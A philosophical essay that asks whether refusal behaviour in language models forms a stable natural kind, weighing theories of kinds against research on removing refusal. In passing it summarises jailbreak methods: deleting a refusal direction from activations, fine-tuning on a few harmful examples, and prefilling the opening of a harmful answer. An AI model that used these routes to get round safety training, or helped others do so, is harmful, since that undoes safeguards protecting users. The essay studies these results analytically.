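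The permanence of the removal is weak evidence against refusal, because a model's weights do not change while people use it. If someone edited the weights so that a model could no longer do long division, that ability would not return either. The lack of recovery would count against refusal in particular only if refusal failed to recover where other abilities do. Such recovery might happen within a single run of the network, when later parts compensate, which researchers call self-repair. It might also happen during further training, where some researchers report elasticity, a drift back toward what a model learned in pretraining. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Jie and colleagues, 2026) reports redundant features that stay dormant until someone suppresses earlier ones, which hints that refusal can self-repair.

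### How much depends on refusal

The selectivity of removal can also support the argument through an idea that the philosopher William Wimsatt calls generative entrenchment. In *Generative Entrenchment, Modularity and Evolvability*, Wimsatt and Schank (2004) picture an organism as a network, with arrows from each part to the parts it affects. A part's entrenchment is how much of the network lies downstream of it. In one of their example networks, a path starts at node 16, runs through five other nodes and ends at node 3. A change at node 16 can disturb everything along the path, while a change to the last connection affects only node 3.

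The risk grows quickly with the number of dependent parts. Suppose that a change to one part has a 0.9 chance of leaving any given dependent part in working order, independently of the rest. The chance that all *n* of them still work is then

*P* = 0.9ⁿ,

which is 0.9 for one dependent part and about 0.12 for twenty. The numbers are invented, but in Wimsatt and Schank's simplest models the chance that a change is an improvement also falls exponentially. They therefore expect evolution to preserve entrenched features and to alter the others more freely.

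Wimsatt and Schank tested this by modifying a simulation by the biologist Stuart Kauffman, in which networks of 20 genes and 20 connections mutated and reproduced for 1,000 generations. In Kauffman's version, losing any good connection reduced fitness by the same amount, and random connections replaced about 45 percent of the good ones. Wimsatt and Schank changed the simulation so that losing a connection reduced fitness more when more genes lay downstream of it. The networks still lost about half of their good connections, but almost all of the lost connections had few genes depending on them.

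Wimsatt extends the idea to technology in *Engineering Design Principles in Natural and Artificial Systems*, so it is reasonable to apply it to language models. If much of a model depended on refusal, deleting the refusal direction should have caused widespread damage. But most test scores hardly changed, apart from a small drop on the test of popular falsehoods. So little else in the model seems to depend on refusal, except perhaps its willingness to correct conspiracy theories.

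Low entrenchment would not show that refusal is flimsy, because modularity, duplication and redundancy all reduce entrenchment, as Wimsatt and Schank themselves say. A healthy person can usually donate a kidney and live normally because the other kidney does the same work, but that doesn't show that kidneys are unimportant. Entrenchment also differs from the mechanisms Boyd was interested in, because those support a feature, while entrenchment concerns what depends on it. Very little in your body depends on your eye color, but it stays much the same throughout your adult life.

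Entrenchment helps the argument more when applied to further training. In evolution, a feature tends to last if much depends on it, because organisms that lose it do badly. Similarly, if losing refusal also made a model worse at mathematics, training it on mathematics might bring refusal back. Since deleting refusal leaves mathematics nearly intact in most models, ordinary training is unlikely to restore it. This extrapolates from a theory about evolving organisms, but it identifies one possible maintaining mechanism that refusal probably lacks.

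### Two meanings of "homeostatic"

The weakest step is the claim that a maintaining mechanism would resist or repair disturbances. It assumes the physiological sense of "homeostatic", in which a body actively returns to its normal state. Serpico and Guala use roughly this sense in arguing that Boyd's picture of kinds is too static. But "homeostatic" can also mean only that the properties have a common cause. De Canson uses this weaker sense, counting a mechanism as homeostatic if it generates similarity among the members of a kind.

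Her main example is multiple sclerosis. Immune cells damage the sheath around nerve fibers, and this common cause explains why patients lose vision, why lesions appear on their brain scans and why drugs that dampen the immune system often help. Her account does not depend on whether the disease would return after treatment.

Boyd's 1991 wording requires only that a common cause produce the properties together, even if it never restores them. The word "maintain" in the 1988 version suggests a more active mechanism, but that version also allows for the presence of some properties simply making others more likely. This clearly happens in the refusal cluster, since even a model that nobody has trained to refuse usually goes on refusing once its answer has begun with "I cannot".

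If a common cause is enough to make something a kind, easy removal may even be evidence that refusal is one. Iron deficiency anemia is another of de Canson's examples. Too little iron means too little hemoglobin, so the tissues run short of oxygen and the patient becomes breathless, dizzy and tired. Iron tablets are cheap, usually clear up all three symptoms with few other effects, and keep them away as long as the patient gets enough iron. Because one treatment relieves all three symptoms, we have reason to think they had the same cause.

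Similarly, when researchers delete one direction and a model stops refusing requests about malware, harassment and privacy, the natural explanation is that those refusals had a common cause. This explains only part of the refusal cluster, since recognition of harm and the wording of refusals seemed to survive deletion in at least one model. But the deleted direction seems to have made the model decline requests on many subjects, which is the sort of regularity Boyd wanted mechanisms to explain.

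### A thermostat with the power off

Even a mechanism that actively keeps something stable may not work all the time. The thermostat in Slater's guest room keeps the room comfortable when it is on, but when he has no guests, he switches off the heat and the temperature follows the weather. The thermostat is clearly a homeostatic mechanism, but it can't explain a steady temperature unless it is likely to stay powered. Slater imagines building a robot to switch it back on whenever it fails, but points out that something would have to keep the robot working too. He concludes that having a homeostatic mechanism is not enough to make a cluster stable.

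Refusal training maintains refusal while it is running. If refusal weakened halfway through, more of the model's answers would score badly and the training would strengthen it again. This correction stops once the developer freezes the weights. Anyone who later removes refusal by deleting a direction or fine-tuning the model on harmful examples would therefore see no recovery, however strong the correction had been during training.

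A defender of the argument could accept this. If the only mechanism that maintained refusal stopped before release, nothing maintains refusal in the model people use. But the mechanism may not be training. De Canson distinguishes the historical cause of a disease from its underlying cause. Smoking may be the historical cause of a lung cancer, but the underlying cause is the uncontrolled division of cells in the lung, and only the underlying cause defines the disease. In these terms, training is the historical cause of refusal. The underlying cause is whatever in the finished model turns a harmful request into a refusal, and that operates in every conversation.

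The strength of the argument also depends on what kind of disturbance stops the model from refusing. A working thermostat turns up the heating when someone opens a window. If someone cuts its wire, it does nothing, but that doesn't make it a bad thermostat. Deleting the refusal direction looks a lot like cutting the wire. Fine-tuning is probably similar, because it changes the weights that produce the refusals. Supplying the opening of a harmful answer is closer to opening a window, because it leaves the model itself unchanged. A few words of such an opening led Llama-2-7B-Chat to a harmful answer a little under half of the time, so its refusal was only partly robust to this disturbance. Results of this kind are less dramatic than the removal experiments, but they are better evidence for the argument.

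Slater also doubts that a kind needs a maintaining mechanism. He discusses two species of fruit fly, *Drosophila persimilis* and *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, which biologists initially thought were physically identical. The species do not interbreed, so gene exchange can't explain why they stay alike. They share an ancestry, and Slater suggests that clusters like theirs can last because little disturbs them. A model's weights are perhaps the extreme case, since a stored file stays the same until somebody changes it. A cluster that survives this way could be reliable while undisturbed and still disappear at the first serious interference.

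Slater therefore requires only that a cluster of properties be stable. He prefers a form of stability in which some of the properties indicate the others, rather than one in which an individual keeps them all. Onishi and Serpico argue that this requires too little, because some scientific inferences make sense only if we consider the process underlying a cluster. That is a reason to keep something like Boyd's mechanisms. But an underlying process need not repair damage, so their objection does not support the claim about repair.

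### Where the mechanism ends

The argument also assumes that there is a fact about which mechanism would hold refusal together. Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, argues that human conventions partly decide this. They help determine which mechanism defines a kind, when two mechanisms count as the same type, and where one mechanism stops and another starts. The last is a problem for refusal. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* traces the refusal direction back to earlier features in the network. For a prompt about hugging, the most influential was a feature for sexual content. Deleting the refusal direction destroys the mechanism if the mechanism is just that direction, but removes only one part of it if the mechanism also includes such earlier features and the tendency to continue a refusal once it has begun.

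How finely to divide refusals is a similar choice. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many separate features. They found that different refusals share a small core of features, with a long tail of others specific to a style or subject. Different directions mostly changed how a model refused and had less effect on whether it did. A tester who only wants to know whether a model will answer can therefore treat refusal as one thing, though someone who wants to know why it lectures one user and apologizes to another might reasonably divide it into several.

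Conventions do not make the choice arbitrary, however. In discussing how language models track truth, *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that researchers choose which similarities and disturbances matter to their field, but whether a classification supports prediction under those conditions depends on the world. De Canson makes much the same argument about disease. Doctors sometimes treat relapsing-remitting and primary-progressive multiple sclerosis as one disease and sometimes as two, depending on what they need to know. But no purpose could make multiple sclerosis and heart disease a single disease, because no single mechanism underlies just those two. Similarly, people may disagree about whether refusals to explain bomb-making and refusals to give out private phone numbers belong together, but grouping all answers that contain the word "cannot", including "penguins cannot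 fly", would be a bad classification for any purpose.

The reply works only if researchers settle on the purpose, the disturbance and what would count as failure before they see the results. The removal experiments only partly meet this condition, because Arditi and colleagues chose each model's direction for how well it turned refusal off and on. A search like that is designed to find the point where refusal is easiest to control, and it would find such a point even in a well-maintained mechanism, if the mechanism had one.

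## The case that refusal is only a late and thin addition

Refusal may be easy to remove because developers add it after pretraining has formed nearly everything else in the model, use far less training to do it, and mainly change the first few words of an answer. Similarly, an oak seedling is easier to uproot than a hundred-year-old oak because it has had less time to grow, though both are oaks. If these facts about training fully explain why refusal is easy to remove, the removal experiments measured when and how heavily developers had trained it, and they leave open whether refusal is a stable kind.

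"Late" and "thin" are separate claims, since a developer could train refusal heavily at the end or lightly at the beginning. In practice, refusal training is both late and thin because post-training comes after pretraining and is shorter.

The comparison with the oak assumes that refusal, like a seedling, already has what makes it the kind of thing it is and only needs time. But refusal may be more like wet concrete, which is easy to scoop up because nothing holds it together yet. If so, its lateness only explains why it lacks a maintaining mechanism. A defender of refusal therefore has to show that something people made on purpose can be a kind at all, and then say what keeps its properties together. Nobody seems to have published this defense, but philosophers who write about dogs, corkscrews and banknotes have supplied most of the arguments it would need.

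### Kinds that people made

Many philosophers require natural kinds to be independent of human thought. Refusal fails that requirement, because people decide what a model should refuse and train it accordingly. Ereshefsky, in *Natural Kinds, Mind Independence, and Defeasibility*, objects that the requirement would also exclude synthetic chemicals and genetically modified organisms. These exist only because people made them, but scientists still study them and use the results to predict their behavior.

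The philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi (2023) argues in *Natural Kinds* that the "natural" in "natural kind" should contrast with "arbitrary" and that artificial things can qualify. Even when a kind depends on our minds, we can't always change it at will, the way a novelist can change a character, so this dependence doesn't make the kind unreal. People created the domestic dog by selective breeding, for example, but they can't change dogs at will. Similarly, peahens' preferences shaped the peacock's tail, which is no less real for it. Developers are in much the same position with refusal. They can rewrite a policy in an afternoon, but the models they have already trained will go on refusing what they refused before.

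Some kinds depend on people's attitudes more than others do. Khalidi (2015), in *Three Kinds of Social Kinds*, points out that a recession can happen without anyone having beliefs about recessions. Money requires people to have certain attitudes toward money in general, but an unnoticed coin behind the sofa is still money. Permanent residency depends on attitudes even more, since someone has to regard each particular person as a permanent resident. Refusal is like money, because an answer counts as a refusal only if some developer has a policy, but nobody at the company has to know about that particular answer.

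Ereshefsky would replace the old requirement with one about the links a classification makes between properties, as "gold" links having 79 protons with conducting electricity. Evidence must be able to show that at least some of these links are false, and they should also have survived serious testing. If a government decided that every permanent resident must be able to swim, the link between residency and swimming would hold by law, and no sociologist could discover that it didn't. A Canadian hundred-dollar bill is a mixed case. The Bank of Canada decides what it looks like, but economists have to find out how many are in circulation.

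Refusal is mixed in the same way. OpenAI decides that its models should not give out the Toronto mayor's personal number, and no experiment could show that OpenAI is wrong about its own policy. But only testing can show whether a model that declines in English also declines in French. Empirical links like this one make refusal eligible to be a kind.

Being eligible to count as a kind shows little by itself, because Ereshefsky's standard is lenient. He accepts that pens could be a kind if NASA were testing which ones to send into space. Tests have also cast doubt on some of the links in the refusal cluster. For example, recognizing harm no longer seemed to lead to declining when Arditi and colleagues deleted the refusal direction from Llama 3 8B.

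### Copies, intentions and functions

If people can make kinds, it matters how the members come to resemble one another. Crawford Elder thinks they are copied from earlier members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* explains his idea of a copied kind with cats' whiskers and floor lamps, which both help their owners get around in the dark. Cats inherit whiskers, and people copy lamps, because earlier ones did that job well. A copied kind therefore has a characteristic shape, a function that explains why the copying continues, and a usual place among other things, such as a lamp's place beside an armchair. Elder thinks the kind does not depend on what any one lamp maker has in mind, because the copying began before she started work.

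Refusal fits this description fairly well. It has a recognizable form (an apology, then a statement that the assistant cannot help), and developers keep using it because they expect it to stop harmful material from reaching users. But Elder's kinds need quite specific shapes. Güngür, in *Artifact Concept Pluralism*, repeats the objection that corkscrews vary too much in shape to form a copied kind, and that only narrower groups such as winged corkscrews qualify. Similarly, when OpenAI moved in 2025 toward giving the most helpful answer within safety limits, many of its models' responses changed form but kept much the same purpose. On Elder's account, the apologetic refusal may be a copied kind even if refusal in general is not.

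Thomasson (2003), in *Realism and Human Kinds*, instead gives makers the deciding role. To make a cup, a potter must have a reasonably definite idea of what a cup is and largely succeed in carrying it out. A cup that leaks is a bad cup, but if the clay flies off the wheel, she hasn't made a cup. Thomasson also counts the people who design mass-production machinery as makers, so a developer could be the maker of refusal even though an automatic procedure adjusts the weights.

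On her account, the makers of cups cannot be badly wrong about what a cup is, because their own ideas determine it, whereas everyone could be badly wrong about the nature of gold. If refusal were an artifact kind of this sort, we could learn its nature by asking developers what they intended, and the removal experiments would be irrelevant.

But developers had to discover a good deal about the refusal they made. No published policy specifies that refusal should depend on the first few words of an answer, or that a single direction in the model's activations should largely control it. Thomasson's account allows for unintended products of human work, such as scrap metal and sawdust, which are not artifacts in her strict sense because nobody set out to make them. She also excludes footpaths that people wear into a field by taking the shortest route. Güngür, who calls paths and villages "twilight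 kinds", treats them as a problem for Thomasson's theory, since most of us would still call a path an artifact. Whatever makes a model refuse seems similar to such a path, because training rewarded one refusal after another and produced a mechanism that nobody had designed. Thomasson's account therefore applies to the policy, while the mechanism is open to investigation like anything else.

Perhaps refusal should be classified only by what it does. Ereshefsky and Reydon (2015), in *Scientific kinds*, argue that Boyd's account leaves out many groupings that scientists use successfully, including functional kinds. Members of a functional kind share a role but can differ in how they fill it. Khalidi's example is the thermostat. Some thermostats use a strip of two metals and others an electrical sensor, but they all switch the heating on and off. Arctic cod and some Antarctic fish both make proteins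 that stop them from freezing, though they use different genes. If refusal is a functional kind, models could refuse through quite different mechanisms and their refusals would still belong to it. The ease of removing refusal would then matter very little to whether it is a kind.

This makes it easy for refusal to count as a kind, but classifying it this way gives little information about its mechanism. Someone who knows that a box on the wall is a thermostat knows what it does but has little idea which wire to cut to disable it. Similarly, a researcher who knows only that two models both refuse has little reason to expect an attack on one to work on the other. Justifying that expectation was the main practical reason for asking whether refusal is a kind.

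Ereshefsky and Reydon accept a grouping that scientists use only if the method of sorting serves its purpose, some part of the scheme can be tested, and the scheme leads to new and successful classifications, at least compared with its rivals. If the purpose is to find out whether a model declined, sorting answers by stock phrases does poorly on the first requirement, because a model can use such a phrase and still comply. Sorting by what the answer gives the user should do better. The requirement about rivals is harder to judge. Sorting by interbreeding worked better than sorting by appearance for Slater's two species of fruit fly, and a finer division of refusals might eventually work better than the present one.

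### Maintenance from outside

Seedless grapes cannot spread by seed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Dan Sperber's explanation that they persist because people like eating the fruit and so keep propagating the vines. If you dig up one vine, it won't grow back, but the variety will survive because growers maintain it.

Developers do for refusal what the growers do for their plants. A newly pretrained model doesn't refuse, so developers have to train each new one to do so, and they have done this over many releases. Removing refusal from a downloaded Llama model doesn't affect the next model that Meta trains. The argument that refusal is not a stable kind relied on the claim that it gives way and does not come back, which is true of the edited copy but not of the series of models it came from.

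Boyd's theory seems to allow for this. Ereshefsky and Reydon stress that he counts almost anything that causes properties to keep occurring together as a homeostatic mechanism, including shared ancestry and similar surroundings. Khalidi describes three causes that the philosopher Ruth Millikan gives for the similarity of copied things: they are copied from the same models, they arise in response to the same environment, and they serve some function. Developers could supply all three, since they reuse training methods that worked before, expect many of the same harmful requests, and want the refusals for the same purpose.

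This suggests that refusal is a feature of a lineage, such as the successive models of one company, and that a single model has it only as a member of that lineage. But a breed depends on both the lineage and the individual animal. Breeders keep Labradors alike from one generation to the next, while a particular Labrador remains one because of its own genes and body, without needing a breeder. A released model likewise carries its refusal in its weights. In de Canson's terms, the lineage is only the historical cause of that refusal, and the underlying cause is inside the model.

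Refusal in different companies' models does not need a common origin to be a single kind. Khalidi distinguishes kinds whose members share one origin, such as species, from kinds whose members have the same type of history, such as sedimentary rocks. Sedimentary rocks have formed separately in many places, wherever water, wind or gravity deposited particles that later became compacted. Sandstone that crumbles in your hand is as much a sedimentary rock as the hardest limestone. If refusal is what results when a developer adds safety training to a pretrained model, then refusal in independently trained models could all belong to one kind, even where the training added only a thin layer.

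A critic could reply that this sort of maintenance preserves only a label. If a government keeps its swimming requirement for permanent residents for fifty years, the group of people who meet it will be stable, but only because of the law. Similarly, if OpenAI trains every model to match its policy, perhaps only the policy has lasted. The policy also changes; OpenAI has reconsidered its rules on erotica, for example, and a model it trained after such a change might refuse different requests while everyone still called the behavior refusal. This is a reason to doubt that refusal is a real kind if, as Khalidi (2018) argues in *Natural kinds as nodes in causal networks*, the members of a real kind share some core properties that cause the rest, while purely conventional categories can lack any such structure.

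The best way to answer the critic is to look for regularities that nobody designed. Dalmatians are unusually prone to deafness, which is linked to the genes behind their white coats. Breeders selected only for the coat, so a vet can infer more from the breed than breeders put into the standard. Refusal also has features that developers are unlikely to have chosen. Refusals on many subjects weaken together, and deleting the refusal direction also weakens a model's resistance to popular falsehoods.

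So the critic is right about what developers ask for but wrong to suppose that they get nothing else. Still, the unplanned features may not be specific to refusal. A tendency to use bullet points, added at the same stage, might also depend on the first few words and disappear after ten examples. In that case, the real kind would be something like "habits added in post-training", and refusal would be one familiar instance.

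Unlike grapes, refusal can change because developers respond to research on it. Khalidi discusses a similar process that Ian Hacking called the looping effect, in which classifying something changes it. Once people classify a practice as child abuse, for example, those who engage in it may stop or hide it. In the case of refusal, Qi and colleagues reported that safety training mainly affected the opening of an answer, and they and others then devised training that also affected later parts of the answer. If developers adopt it, the finding will describe older models better than new ones. Khalidi thinks that a kind can change in this way and still be real, but anyone relying on it has to keep checking whether it has changed.

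### Kinds as paths of development

Serpico and Guala describe a different form of stability, in which timing is central. They call it homeorhesis, from the Greek for "similar flow", and draw on the biologist Conrad Waddington, who compared development to a ball rolling down a hillside with branching valleys. At a fork, a fairly small influence can decide which valley the ball enters. Further down, the sides of the valley return the ball to its course after a small push, and only a large push moves it into the next valley. On their view, a kind is a course of this sort, and a thing belongs to it because of where it is heading.

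Members of one kind can therefore look quite different at different times. A newborn kitten looks and behaves more like a newborn puppy than like a grown cat. Anyone who went by present properties alone might group the two newborns together, even though they will grow into different animals. Such a kind is useful for prediction because it narrows the range of later states.

The cause that first sends something down a valley need not be what keeps it there. Serpico and Guala explain that in cancer, an initial disturbance can start a group of cells toward becoming a tumor, and other changes in the cells may then keep the tumor going after that disturbance no longer matters. They also argue that a patient recovers by a new path rather than by simply reversing the illness, and may end up in a state similar but not identical to that of someone who was never ill.

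This account can be applied to language models, although it is not about them. A model at the end of pretraining is near a fork, because further training can lead one of two almost identical copies to refuse bomb-making requests and the other to answer them. If refusal is a path in this sense, then after enough training the model should keep refusing despite small pushes or ordinary further training. Removing refusal should also leave a model slightly different from one that never had it.

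Refusal does not seem deeply entrenched in current models. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to remove it from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Even fine-tuning on everyday instructions weakened it somewhat in Llama 2, although narrower tasks had much less effect on some other models. A critic could conclude that there is no stable state of refusal for a model to settle into. On the late-and-thin reading, there is such a state, but the developer ended training and froze the weights soon after the model began to settle into it. Both explanations fit what researchers have seen in models that learned to refuse at the end of training, so deciding between them requires models that learned to refuse at some other time.

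Serpico and Guala say that only observation can settle how robust a process is and how far it can be reversed, so their account doesn't predict a particular result. It does give a reason to expect timing to matter, because many complex systems have fewer options as they develop. Early training can influence which stable states a model reaches at all.

### What should happen if training starts earlier

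If refusal is easy to remove because it is added late and thinly, the same behavior should be harder to remove when developers train it earlier or more heavily. In a hypothetical test of timing, a researcher trains two copies of a model on the same 10,000 examples of refusal, one near the start of pretraining and the other at the end. She then trains both on harmful examples until each answers half of a set of harmful test requests. Timing matters a great deal if the late copy needs ten harmful examples and the early copy needs a thousand, but not if both need about ten. To test the amount of training separately, she would keep the stage the same and compare 10,000 refusal examples with a million.

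A second comparison keeps the timing fixed and changes the behavior. A model could be taught a harmless habit, such as ending every answer with a rhyme, at the same stage and with the same amount of training as refusal. If lateness and thinness fully explain why refusal is easy to remove, the habit should be about as easy to remove. If refusal were much easier to remove, something about refusal itself would have to explain the difference, and the case that it lacks a maintaining mechanism would be stronger.

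A model trained early may partly lose what it learned as it goes on to process an enormous amount of other text, and this could hide the effect. A researcher therefore has to check that both copies refuse equally well before she tries to remove refusal. She also has to define "more heavily." Qi and colleagues made refusal extend further into Llama 2's answers, but harmful fine-tuning could still remove it, so thickness in that sense was not enough. The phrase could also mean more examples, more varied examples or more changes to the weights, and the prediction could hold for only one of these.

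Even if early refusal proved durable, that might be because it had acquired a maintaining mechanism that late refusal never gets. Early refusal could then satisfy the strictest reading of Boyd, but the refusal in today's models still would not. To defend today's refusal as a kind, one would have to appeal to the developers who keep retraining it, to a shared function, or to the view that a kind's weakest members belong to it as fully as its strongest.

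## The case that removal is the wrong test

Francium is a chemical element, but even in its longest-lived form, half of the atoms spontaneously turn into other elements, mostly radium, within about 22 minutes. Chemists do not conclude from this that francium is less of a kind than gold. Perhaps, then, whether refusal is a kind does not depend on how easily a model loses it, or on whether late training explains the loss. Slater's account of kinds supplies most of the premises for this view. He writes about biology, chemistry and medicine, so the application to refusal is a reconstruction.

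### Two meanings of "stable"

Slater distinguishes two senses in which a cluster of properties can be stable. A cluster has instance stability if an individual that has the properties does not easily lose them. It has cliquish stability if finding some of the properties in an individual makes it likely that the rest are present. He illustrates cliquish stability with a clique of five friends. If you see Peg, Quinn and Ralph at the mall, Sarah and Tim are probably there too. The inference is good even if they all leave in five minutes, as long as they tend to go around together.

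He thinks instance stability is too strong a requirement, because individuals can change kind. A protein denatures (loses its folded shape) outside its usual temperature range. The proteins in an egg white do this within a minute or so in a hot pan and don't refold when the egg cools, but biochemists still treat those proteins as kinds. Mallozzi, in *Putting Modal Metaphysics First*, gives the example of a lead statue that turns into silver. It is arguably still the same statue, although it is now a different kind of metal. An edited Llama 3 might likewise be the same model but no longer one that refuses.

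Instance stability is also too weak. Someone with red hair, a Welsh surname and a scar on the left knee will probably have all three for life. But if you meet a red-haired person with a Welsh surname, you have no reason to expect a scar. Properties can therefore persist together in a person without supporting the inferences that make kinds useful.

Slater therefore defines the stability of kinds in terms of inference. He writes [ϕ] for a cluster and [ϕ₁], [ϕ₂] and so on for sub-clusters, each of which contains some of its properties. The cluster is cliquishly stable if, for every individual *x* and for many of the sub-clusters,

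*p* □→ (([ϕ₁]*x* ⇒ [ϕ]*x*) ∧ ([ϕ₂]*x* ⇒ [ϕ]*x*) ∧ …).

The symbol ⇒ means "makes it probable that", ∧ means "and", and □→ means "if this had been so, then that would have been so". The condition is that even if *p* had been the case, having any of these sub-clusters would still have made it probable that *x* had the cluster. Having the cluster means having many of its properties, but not necessarily all. The condition must also hold when one supposition is added to another, so that if *q* had been the case, then if *p* had been the case, the inferences would still have been good.

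For refusal, [ϕ] is the cluster of five properties, and [ϕ₁] might be declining in the usual wording. Let *p* be "the user had typed in capital letters" and *q* be "the request had come at the end of a long conversation". If the cluster is cliquishly stable, a model that declined in the usual wording would probably still have had most of the other properties in those circumstances. The formula does not require the model to keep any of these properties over time.

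Slater excludes suppositions that contradict the laws of nature, contradict the inferences themselves, or are irrelevant to the inquiry. Supposing that someone edits a model by deleting a direction does not contradict the inferences, even though the deletion might cause one to fail. So someone who defends refusal as a stable kind can set editing aside only by showing that it is irrelevant to the inquiry.

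### A hundred models and their edited copies

Suppose a researcher tests 100 unedited models, then an edited copy of each. All the counts in the table are invented. In one scenario, the edit removes the whole refusal cluster from most of the copies. In the other, it leaves recognition of harm intact.

| Invented counts | Unedited models | Edited copies, everything lost together | Edited copies, recognition spared |
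|---|---|---|---|
| Decline in the usual wording | 95 | 10 | 10 |
| Recognize harm | 95 | 10 | 95 |
| Have all five properties | 90 | 9 | 9 |

Instance stability is very low in both versions. Of the 90 models that had all five properties, only 9 (10 percent) still have them after the edit.

The inference from declining to the other properties holds up much better after editing. Among the unedited models, 90 of the 95 that decline in the usual wording have the whole cluster. Few edited copies still decline, but 9 out of 10 of those that do have it too. Someone who sees a model decline can therefore be fairly confident that it has the other properties, even without knowing whether anyone has edited it.

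The two versions differ when the inference starts from recognizing harm. If the edit removes all the properties together, 9 of the 10 edited copies that recognize harm also have the other properties. If the edit spares recognition, only 9 of 95 do. Knowing that a model recognizes harm is then very little help in predicting whether it will decline. Slater requires the inferences to hold for many sub-clusters but doesn't say how many. One such failure might therefore not disqualify refusal, but several would.

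Removal experiments can provide evidence about whether refusal is a kind if researchers also measure the other properties afterwards. The number of models that decline falls from 95 to 10 in both versions, so a researcher who counted only refusals could not tell the versions apart. Most of the published experiments did little more than count refusals, though the one edited Llama 3 8B that could still sort requests looks more like the right-hand column.

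### Taking a proton from gold

A gold atom has 79 protons and a platinum atom has 78. If you could remove one proton from every atom in a gold ring, you would have a platinum ring, which would be white instead of yellow and have a melting point about 700 degrees Celsius higher. This small change to each atom would remove everything distinctive of gold. It would confirm that the number of protons was responsible for gold's other distinctive properties, and no chemist would take it as evidence that gold is not a kind.

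Godman, Mallozzi and Papineau (2020), in *Essential Properties Are Super-Explanatory*, argue that kinds typically have a core of this sort. A super-explanatory property explains why the members of a kind share so many other properties. Mallozzi's main example is silver. Its 47 protons explain its melting point, softness, resistance to corrosion and electrical conductivity, whereas its shine explains none of these. The core need not be a mechanism. As de Canson points out, an element's core is just the number of its protons, and a mechanism would need parts that do something.

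If refusal has a super-explanatory property, one that accounts for its other features, then a single well-placed change should remove it cleanly, just as iron tablets cure iron-deficiency anemia. The removal experiments therefore count in favor of refusal being a kind. Groupings without such a property are harder to abolish with a single change. No one alteration would stop carrots, lettuce and peas from being culinary vegetables, because cooks don't group them by any one feature of the plants.

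The comparison with gold has a weakness, since a gold atom's protons are very hard to remove. Fire, acid and hammering leave all 79 in place, and changing the number takes a nuclear reaction. Gold therefore shows that one change at a single point can destroy a kind, but not that the change can be easy to make, which francium and egg white illustrate better.

A more serious problem is that many things share a single point of control without sharing a common nature. Closing the main valve in a house stops the kitchen tap, the shower and the garden hose. The valve explains why they all stopped, but hardly anything else about them. The refusal direction could be like the valve. To be super-explanatory, it would have to explain the properties that refusals share, not only why they all stop when it is removed.

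The evidence is mixed on whether the properties of refusal depend together on the refusal direction. When Arditi and colleagues added the direction, models declined harmless requests and also called them dangerous or illegal, so adding it produced more than one property. But in Llama 3 8B, the wording of refusals and the recognition of harm seemed to survive when the direction was deleted. By contrast, a gold ring would not keep its color if every atom lost a proton.

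Mallozzi stresses that a core produces its effects only in suitable surroundings. Silver looks white and shiny partly because of the laws of reflection and the way human eyes work, and with different laws it might have been blue and dull. So the fact that the direction does nothing without the rest of the network is not an objection.

### What brain injuries can show

After certain strokes, a patient can write a sentence but cannot read it back. Neuropsychologists call this a dissociation, a loss of one ability that spares others, and they treat it as evidence that the lost ability depends on its own component. People learn to read late and by instruction, as models learn to refuse. If an ability learned this way can still have its own component, then a model that stops refusing but can still do school mathematics gives some evidence that refusal has one too. A component that does the same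 job in many models would be a good candidate for what underlies a kind.

One standard objection to this inference is that the lost ability may simply have been the more demanding one. A student with a fever may fail at calculus and still manage addition, but that doesn't show that calculus has its own part of the brain. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which a second patient shows the opposite pattern. After an operation in 1953, the patient known as H.M. could repeat a string of digits normally but formed almost no new lasting memories. Another patient, K.F., could repeat only about two digits but learned lists of words normally. Difficulty alone can't explain both patients. The equivalent for refusal would be an edit that ruined a model's arithmetic and left its refusals intact. Without such an edit, refusal might just be easier to disrupt than arithmetic.

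Even a double dissociation can wrongly suggest that two abilities depend on separate, dedicated parts. In the early 1990s, the psychologists David Plaut and Tim Shallice built a small neural network that read words, then damaged it in different places. Damage to one set of connections affected abstract words more than concrete ones, while severe damage to another set did the reverse. Neither set was dedicated to abstract or to concrete words. This result is hard to dismiss as irrelevant to language models, since it came from a neural network.

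A component may also have a different function from the one its removal suggests. The psychologist Richard Gregory pointed out that a radio may howl when a resistor is removed, but that this does not mean the resistor's function is to suppress howls. Similarly, a model may comply with harmful requests once a direction is removed, even if that direction normally has a broader function or little to do with refusal.

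A related problem is what to call the component. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, discuss attempts to find beliefs inside language models. One classifier learned to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations. It was trained only on affirmative statements and failed on negated ones, so it had not found a general representation of truth. They recommend testing behavior in a wide range of contexts before naming an internal state after a mental one. By the same reasoning, a direction whose removal stops refusals might represent harm, illegality or official disapproval. To find out which, a researcher needs to test requests that have some of these properties but not others, such as a harmful request that is legal.

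Neuropsychologists also worry that an injured brain reorganizes itself, so that the patient's abilities are not just the normal ones minus those the damaged part supported. Direction deletion mostly avoids this problem, because the researcher can test the model immediately, with the rest of its weights unchanged, and then restore the original exactly. Fine-tuning is more like what happens in an injured brain, because it can change weights throughout the network.

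Selection is more of a problem for deletion. Neuropsychologists are more likely to write up a patient with one striking deficit than one with ten vague ones. Arditi and colleagues likewise preferred directions that had little effect on other behavior, so some of the sparing they observed came from the search itself. But they found an effective direction in all 13 of their models, which is much better evidence than a single case. It is fairly likely that these models have some common way of controlling refusal, but less certain that it is specific to refusal.

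### Which disturbances count

How much the removal experiments matter depends most on Slater's rule that only relevant suppositions count. He gives the example of a heart attack. Doctors have reason to ask whether it would have been milder if the patient had received epinephrine sooner or had exercised for years, but not whether it would have been milder if humans had evolved differently. An earlier injection is like things they can do for the next patient, while a different evolutionary past is not, so the difference doesn't depend on what doctors happen to find interesting.

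A disturbance can be relevant even if nobody can control it. Ecologists can't control how predator numbers change from year to year, but a cluster that is useful in ecology has to survive those changes, though it need not have survived if the climate had been different ten million years ago.

When a company runs a model on its own computers and offers no fine-tuning, users can rephrase a request, translate it or spread it over a long conversation, but they can't directly edit the weights or activations. For a researcher studying how the model treats its users, rephrasing is like the earlier injection, and deleting the refusal direction is like the different evolutionary past. If the refusal cluster holds together under everything users can do, it may be a kind for her purposes, even if an engineer at the company could remove it quickly.

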